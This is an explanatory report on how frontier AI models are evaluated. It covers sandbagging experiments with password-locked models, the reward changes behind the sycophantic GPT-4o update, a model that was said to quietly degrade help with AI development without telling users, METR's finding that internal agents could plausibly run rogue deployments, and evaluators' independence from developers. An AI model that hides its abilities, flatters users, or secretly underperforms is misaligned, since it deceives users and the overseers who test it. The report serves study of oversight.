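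A single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability. Examples from other tasks did not work, and neither did training a model to stop refusing. An evaluator would therefore need examples of the dangerous task itself.

Training also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding abilities, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a serious problem for an evaluator testing for deception, but it matters much less to one measuring how dangerous a model could become, who needs the higher score in either case. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

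Fine-tuning remains the most widely adopted method for recovering hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead adjusted a signal inside the model while it ran, without retraining it. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the right adjustment depends on how the model came to hide its ability, which an evaluator may not know.

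### How access and effort change the verdict

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores above 50% on some test. The model scores 30% as served, 45% after a quick attempt at fine-tuning, and 55% after thorough fine-tuning.

| What the evaluator does | Score | Result against the 50% line |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to the served model | 30% | 20 points below |
| Fine-tunes for two days on a few examples | 45% | 5 points below |
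| Fine-tunes for several weeks with the developer's tools | 55% | 5 points above |

All three measurements can be accurate. If the model is closed and customers cannot fine-tune it, 30% fairly describes what they can get, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, 55% is the better guide, and someone may later get a higher score. The 45% result could mislead readers most, because the evaluator can truthfully say that it fine-tuned the model and found it safe. A report needs to state both the score and how much effort went into the training.

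Asking the served model more questions makes the evaluator more certain of its score but gives no information about the fine-tuned model. For a test of *n* independent questions, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 questions, the 95% range around the served model's 30% is roughly 21% to 39%, well below the line. With 400 questions, it narrows to between 25.5% and 34.5%.

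A longer test does help with the fine-tuned score. With 100 questions, its range is 45% to 65%, which includes the danger line of 50%. With about 400 questions, the lower end rises to just above that line.

Comparing the new model with others can lead to yet another verdict. If attackers can already download a model that scores 54%, the new one scores only one point higher but still exceeds the threshold. The developer would release it if it considered only the added risk, but not if it considered absolute risk.

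### Who can fine-tune closed models

Outside evaluators of closed models have mostly had to work without fine-tuning. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed the deeper access they knew evaluators had received, which included helpful-only models and the models' written reasoning but not fine-tuning. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, included fine-tuning in its proposed minimum access for evaluators. Access was still voluntary then, and it isn't publicly clear whether any evaluator can now fine-tune a closed frontier model before release.

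Ordinary customers can fine-tune some closed models through a paid service, as Microsoft's cloud has allowed with GPT-4o. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators when a model's users can fine-tune it too. UK AISI counts the launch of a fine-tuning service as a reason to test a model again.

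Developers don't always test specialized versions of their models themselves. According to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular tasks, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is evidence that OpenAI did so, though for an open-weight model.

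Testing a helpful-only model can reveal some of what fine-tuning would. Most of the biology gains in the gpt-oss study came from ending refusals and from the browser, so an evaluator with a helpful-only model and a good browsing tool might have found much of the same ability. This approach is less useful against sandbagging, since Taylor and colleagues found that training away refusals did not restore hidden abilities.

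The security argument against fine-tuning access is that a successful test leaves the evaluator with a more harmful model, the data that made it so, and knowledge of how to get around the safeguards. These could leak, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could also misuse the model deliberately. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report made with Google's support, identifies seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended.

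Most of these risks depend on where the training happens. If an evaluator submits its data through a restricted interface, the weights and the fine-tuned model can stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can log every action and close the account on an agreed date. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably keep the risks manageable, although they take staff time that developers may not have and cannot stop an evaluator from remembering what worked. Developers have even less reason to refuse fine-tuning access to an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it from the day of release and the evaluator gets only a few weeks' head start.

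## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: changes made after a model has been tested

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Developers often retrain a model after its release, so people may be using a version that no outside evaluator has seen.

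### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Staff test many small training changes separately, combine them in a single model and test that model before launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

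The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weight of a signal can reverse which answer the training favours. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and user ratings the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.58. If the main signal makes up only 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.74 to 0.68, even though the individual scores are the same. OpenAI has not published its own numbers.

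OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to make release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

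OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings.

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions an outside evaluator. At the time, OpenAI used outside testers for frontier models and risky new products, and published system cards for big launches. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

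### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

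OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. It attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and omitted the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed in its longer account on 2 May. An outside evaluator with editorial control could have published such doubts without waiting for OpenAI.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. With these changes, OpenAI would probably have caught the April fault, but it still controls both the testing and the decision to launch.

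### Who can change a tested model

Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the underlying conditions change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* applies the same rule to every new version of a model, and says that a finding from one workflow or group of users should not automatically carry over to another. By that standard, any earlier finding about GPT-4o needed to be re-examined on 24 April.

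How easily anyone can apply this rule depends on who makes the change.

| Change | Who makes it | Who can test the result | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or a new system prompt | Developer | Developer, and evaluators it admits before release | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through a paid service | Customer | Customer and developer | Yes, by withdrawing the model |
| Fine-tuning of open weights | Anyone with a copy | Whoever has the new version | No |
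| New filters around the model | Developer | Developer; users can test only the filtered model | Yes |

Customers can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This is probably because the model learned to refuse during training, and further training only on helpful answers can weaken that behavior. A bank that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records might test whether it answers questions about mortgages and never notice that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests.

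Those experiments used older models, so the effect may be larger or smaller today. OpenAI made a similar mistake in the GPT-4o update, with far more data and staff, when it weakened a restraint while trying to make its model more helpful. With open weights, the change can also be deliberate, as in OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

### When a filter changes the result

A developer can also change what users receive without retraining the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version reserved for vetted partners, but has additional classifiers (smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block them). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) identifies which version each test used, because tests of Mythos 5 measure the model's underlying ability rather than what the public gets with Fable 5.

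Outside evaluators who had only the public version could not make that choice. Vals AI, which compares models on a range of tests, reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the model had a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI therefore let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows how much this decision mattered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Because the higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong, neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science.

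The same choice lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who saw only the overall score would not have known that the filters had a large effect in one field.

Evaluators could usually tell a blocked answer from a failed one, though this sometimes took extra work. Requests blocked through the API were refused outright. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 took over, and the change appeared only in a separate log. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and that Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

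Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model would deliberately weaken its help with frontier AI development, without telling the user, on tasks such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But an evaluator measuring whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have sent these requests, and could have mistaken a weakened answer for a lack of ability.

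Researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected within hours. The company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its reasons for hiding it. According to Anthropic, users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken longer. A hidden safeguard could target fewer requests and produce fewer false alarms, which let Anthropic release the model sooner.

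Under the new arrangement, Opus 4.8 visibly takes over flagged requests, and the API returns a reason for each refusal. This solves the measurement problem, but Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms. Anthropic also rewrote the system card and listed the changes in a log at the front, so readers can see that the safeguard described is not the original one.

Fable 5 changed again three weeks after its launch. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)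 tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

CAISI's tests concerned misuse, so they did not show how much useful work the new classifier would block. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea. Mercor retested the model on its own benchmarks, and the software engineering score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all the loss came from finding faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores for professional-services work hardly changed. The comparison does not isolate the classifier's effect, but the loss was in the kind of work that Anthropic had said the classifier would affect.

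### Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring gives a developer another chance to catch what its tests missed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the methods in the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI:

- collecting users' feedback and providing channels for reporting problems
- paying people who find faults, and supporting tests by the wider community
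- watching social media and public code repositories
- keeping records of use in ways that protect privacy
- tracking serious incidents and breaches of the rules for using the model

These methods suit different faults. User feedback exposed the GPT-4o problem within days because the problem affected ordinary conversations. But user feedback had also helped cause the problem, and it may not reveal a fault that users enjoy. It is unlikely to reveal a rare ability to help with a weapon, since someone who finds that ability useful has no reason to report it.

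Outside researchers are more likely to find such weaknesses, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Anthropic later opened a programme for researchers to report other ways around the model's cyber safeguards. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can follow public reports and code repositories, but they cannot see how people use copies of a model on their own computers.

### When a changed model must be tested again

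Developers have made some commitments to retest their models. OpenAI's 2025 changes require it to approve a model's behaviour before every launch, including minor updates. Anthropic's system cards explain how a new model affects the conclusions of its latest Risk Report, the company's wider account of the dangers its models pose. In June 2026 Anthropic also promised that when it builds new safeguards in response to significant misuse or ways of bypassing the old ones, it will share them with government partners for independent testing. These commitments are all voluntary, and the developer judges when they apply.

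Developers that sign the EU code must set trigger points for light evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the life of any model that could cause large-scale harm. They can base these trigger points on elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, the number of people with access, or new tools. If the results or later incidents raise concern, the developer expands the assessment.

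A developer must repeat the full risk assessment if the reasons for considering the risk acceptable will foreseeably cease to hold, or if the model's use or its integration into other systems has changed substantially or is about to. The code also requires safety margins for abilities that testers failed to bring out and for safeguards that people may get around.

The second level covers new tools and failed safeguards as well as retraining, because any of these can invalidate the original assessment. But it depends on the developer noticing an important change, which may itself require a test. Light evaluations at fixed points reduce this problem if they measure the right thing, but OpenAI tested GPT-4o before the April release and still missed the fault.

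### Whether compute measures the change

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with responsibility for a model that someone else has modified. A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common estimate of that compute is

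6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The result is the number of basic calculations in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold for a modification is a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴. A customer would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to cross it.

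If the customer instead fine-tunes the model once on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the training uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. A project that used 1% of the original compute would still have to be more than 33 times larger to make the customer a provider.

Compute has advantages as a legal test for deciding who is responsible. A company can estimate it before starting work, and it is easier to determine than whether a model has become more dangerous. A high threshold also spares small firms from a provider's duties when they adapt a model for routine use.

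The amount of additional training compute is a poor guide to whether a model needs retesting. A tiny amount of training had a large effect in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments, while much more training, in the form of extra hacking practice, had little effect on gpt-oss. A filter uses none of the model's training compute, yet Fable 5 lost about 10 points on Mercor's coding test after Anthropic added one.

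A retesting rule could instead depend on the kind of change. Any fine-tuning could trigger a short test of refusals and general behaviour, and any new filter could trigger a comparison of results with and without it. These tests would cost much less than a full evaluation, which the developer would run only if they found a meaningful difference. Customers could run the short test on their own fine-tuned models, but only the developer, or an evaluator with access to the unfiltered model, could run the filter comparison.

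## METR: an evaluator that takes no payment from developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning plan for gpt-oss, is funded by donors and accepts no payment from the developers it evaluates. It still needs developers to give it unreleased models, free computing and internal information, and it has published unusually frank accounts of how that need affects its work.

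Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It left the Alignment Research Center in late 2023 to become a separate non-profit. It mainly studies what AI systems can do without a person directing each step.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR lists the charity Effektiv Spenden and individual donors such as Dylan Field and Geoff Ralston among its supporters. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems. As of August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

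METR also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its donation page. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, Barnes described a looser policy. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule matters because employees of AI companies have become a large potential source of grants. It doesn't mention former employees or foundations that hold developers' shares.

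METR accepts access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use the models without charge. It uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes wrote that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating a particular model.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR said it had recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

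In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but answers the title question "No". Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if its staff had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This is a good reason to let former colleagues evaluate each other's work, but a weaker one for close friends or partners, because METR could assign a different evaluator if it has enough staff.

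### How free access creates dependence

METR gets none of its revenue from developers, so it would fall well within the limit that Brundage and colleagues propose on income from any one client. But much of its work requires a developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone could download.

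METR could use donations to replace the free tokens for models already on sale, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model or an interview with the people who trained it. Unlike a paid evaluator, METR wouldn't lose a client if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would lose the work that its donors fund it to do.

Developers benefit from granting access, because a favourable review from a respected evaluator makes their safety claims more believable. But a developer can choose another evaluator or none, while an evaluator that wants to test Claude before release can get access only from Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

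SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra is an example of such lopsided terms. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and got four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's system card left out the number of days, which became public when SecureBio disclosed it.

### Four developers and one report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Because the assessment covered companies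 rather than single models, METR could choose its dates without waiting for a launch.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. None of the companies had the right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

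This was an improvement on earlier agreements, under which METR had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 went through such a review. Sato of METR later listed what METR had cut, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The pilot's terms still gave the companies considerable protection, because any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and left. Undisclosed withdrawals could also distort the public report. If two of six companies had alarming private reports and withdrew, the public report would describe only the four reassuring cases.

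Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted these redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

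METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced its conduct as well as the formal terms. It was the reason for the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Most evidence about evaluators' dependence concerns incentives. METR's account is unusual in describing choices an evaluator made under that pressure. Leaving out a claim that cannot be defended is ordinary caution, and METR stands by its conclusions. But by avoiding comparisons, METR left out which of the four companies had the weakest controls, which customers and legislators would have wanted to know.

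### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. Its website lists a second exercise from August to October, and those dates match an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic that it published on 5 November. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

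METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out how the terms changed, but the biggest difference was how much Anthropic removed.

| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access | Internal models and their reasoning; non-public information | Test scores of unreleased models, computing and staffing data, surveys, about 15 interviews |
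| What a company could remove | Its non-public information | Any non-public information |
| What METR could disclose about the cuts | Cuts it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Effect on the evidence | No loss important to the conclusions, except where noted | Loss of most of the evidence METR found most informative |

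According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR itself because it was too sensitive. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know more about the cuts than they did after the pilot, but they can check less of METR's reasoning.

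The result depends on how the data are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were treated. Including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. A reader who prefers 1.4 to 2 cannot examine the hidden evidence that might settle the matter. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

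Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

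The safety argument for the cuts is reasonable, since detailed instructions for speeding up AI development could do real harm. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and Anthropic alone decided what to cut. Someone with no stake in the company could read the full report and check whether each cut was necessary. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A second evaluator bound to secrecy could do much the same check, if Anthropic agreed.

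By mid-October, while the acceleration study was still under way, METR had also gained employee-like access at Anthropic and the right to challenge redactions publicly, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. McCandlish described that arrangement as separate from the study.

### Two versions of a critical review

METR also reviews developers' own safety arguments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it check the argument. In May, METR published its finding that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

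Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

A small survey can miss a sizeable minority even when its results are unanimous. Suppose it asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all say no. If a fraction *p* of the whole staff would say yes, the chance that all 20 say no is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. Even a perfect sample would measure only opinion, which may be wrong.

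METR's other main criticism was of the argument's structure. Anthropic considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before then, which could also be dangerous. By November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI assistance, while AI still made few contributions entirely on its own.

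METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. It published both reviews, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended reading the original review. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a critique of a partly repaired argument and might never have learned how weak the original argument was.

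This practice developed over METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's work. In the first, in October 2025, METR noted that both Anthropic's report and the review had gone through several revisions. By March 2026, METR was publishing two reviews of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, one for each version it had received. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but warned that the model might have behaved better because it recognised Anthropic's tests.

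The May review is good evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning and keep the criticism public after Anthropic responded. OpenAI had allowed less in the gpt-oss case, where METR removed a comparison between two versions of a paper at OpenAI's request. But the May review was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate because METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion. The case doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded if METR had called the model dangerous shortly before a launch.

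METR controlled the text of its review, but not what Anthropic put in its own report. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the next Risk Report, from August 2026, differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two"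 would have informed readers better. Because METR had access to the private version, it could challenge wording that outsiders had no means of checking.

### FrontierMath: a payment few people knew about

Unlike METR, Epoch AI took money from a developer, OpenAI, for FrontierMath, its test of mathematical ability, and for a time its contract barred it from disclosing this. Epoch introduced the test in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised paper around the same time, but the funding became widely known only in January 2025. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about it.

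Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding, and OpenAI's access to most of the problems, until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. The payment could matter because OpenAI had questions and answers from a test it was using to advertise its model, and readers who didn't know this could not ask how OpenAI had used them. Epoch later published the terms. It had withheld 50 solutions from OpenAI, which let it check whether a model did equally well on those problems.

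METR's readers know who supports it and what it receives free, so they can take the connection into account. Readers of the November assessment also know that evidence is missing. The FrontierMath contract hid the existence of the relationship, so readers had no reason to look for a problem.

### The objection to philanthropic money

Epoch now relies mainly on donors, one of them very large. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including $70,000 for FrontierMath. The grants total about $34.6 million, almost two-thirds of it from a single grant in October 2026. An evaluator in this position no longer depends on developers, but it would be in serious trouble if one donor stopped giving.

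METR appears to have a broader set of donors, but they can still share an outlook. People who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI usually believe those risks are serious. They are likely to choose evaluators who agree, and an alarming result may help those evaluators raise more money. METR said its $71 million would pay for work on autonomous capabilities, AI that improves itself, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents. It did not name bias or privacy, on which developers themselves report little.

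A donor arguably has less reason than a developer to care how any particular evaluation turns out, because it has no product to launch. METR has also published results that give less cause for alarm. One of its studies found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and it twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. According to Zvi, the team that measured Anthropic's acceleration had not expected to find much.

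This record is good evidence against the charge that METR finds only what its donors fear. It is weaker evidence against the objection that donors influence what METR studies, because an honest evaluator can still spend all its time on the questions its funders consider important. Evaluators with different funders, including governments, would cover a wider range of questions. METR's European contract is a small step in that direction.

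More funding from any source may not help METR much in the short run. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. She has partly blamed fast-rising pay at AI companies, which means METR competes for staff with the companies it evaluates.

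## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic: Accenture and METR

METR did its earlier reviews of Anthropic from outside, using whatever the company agreed to share. In October 2026, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture, a consulting firm, is also to supply embedded evaluators under a deal announced a month earlier. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work but doesn't pay METR.

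### The promise of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which their models become more capable. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether each developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended.

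Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Microsoft head Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

Checking whether a company keeps its commitments is different from testing its models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Someone inside the company with access to the training records could have confirmed this, but no test of a finished model could have.

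### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal six days after the essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, assess alignment, and red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave). Its staff are supposed to have access "comparable to an employee's" and to observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and talk directly to employees.

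Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes a non-exclusive deal, under which Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. The article doesn't mention any right for Accenture to publish. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights. For now, Accenture seems to have less access than the September announcement described.

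Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which is at least $400 million a year between them if spread evenly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most thorough evaluation of one developer would cost several million dollars a year, so the investment presumably covers far more than evaluating Anthropic. Press coverage doesn't break down the investment or state Accenture's fee.

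Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. The two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude-based services and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new ones. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to use Claude Code, a deployment Amodei called Anthropic's largest so far.

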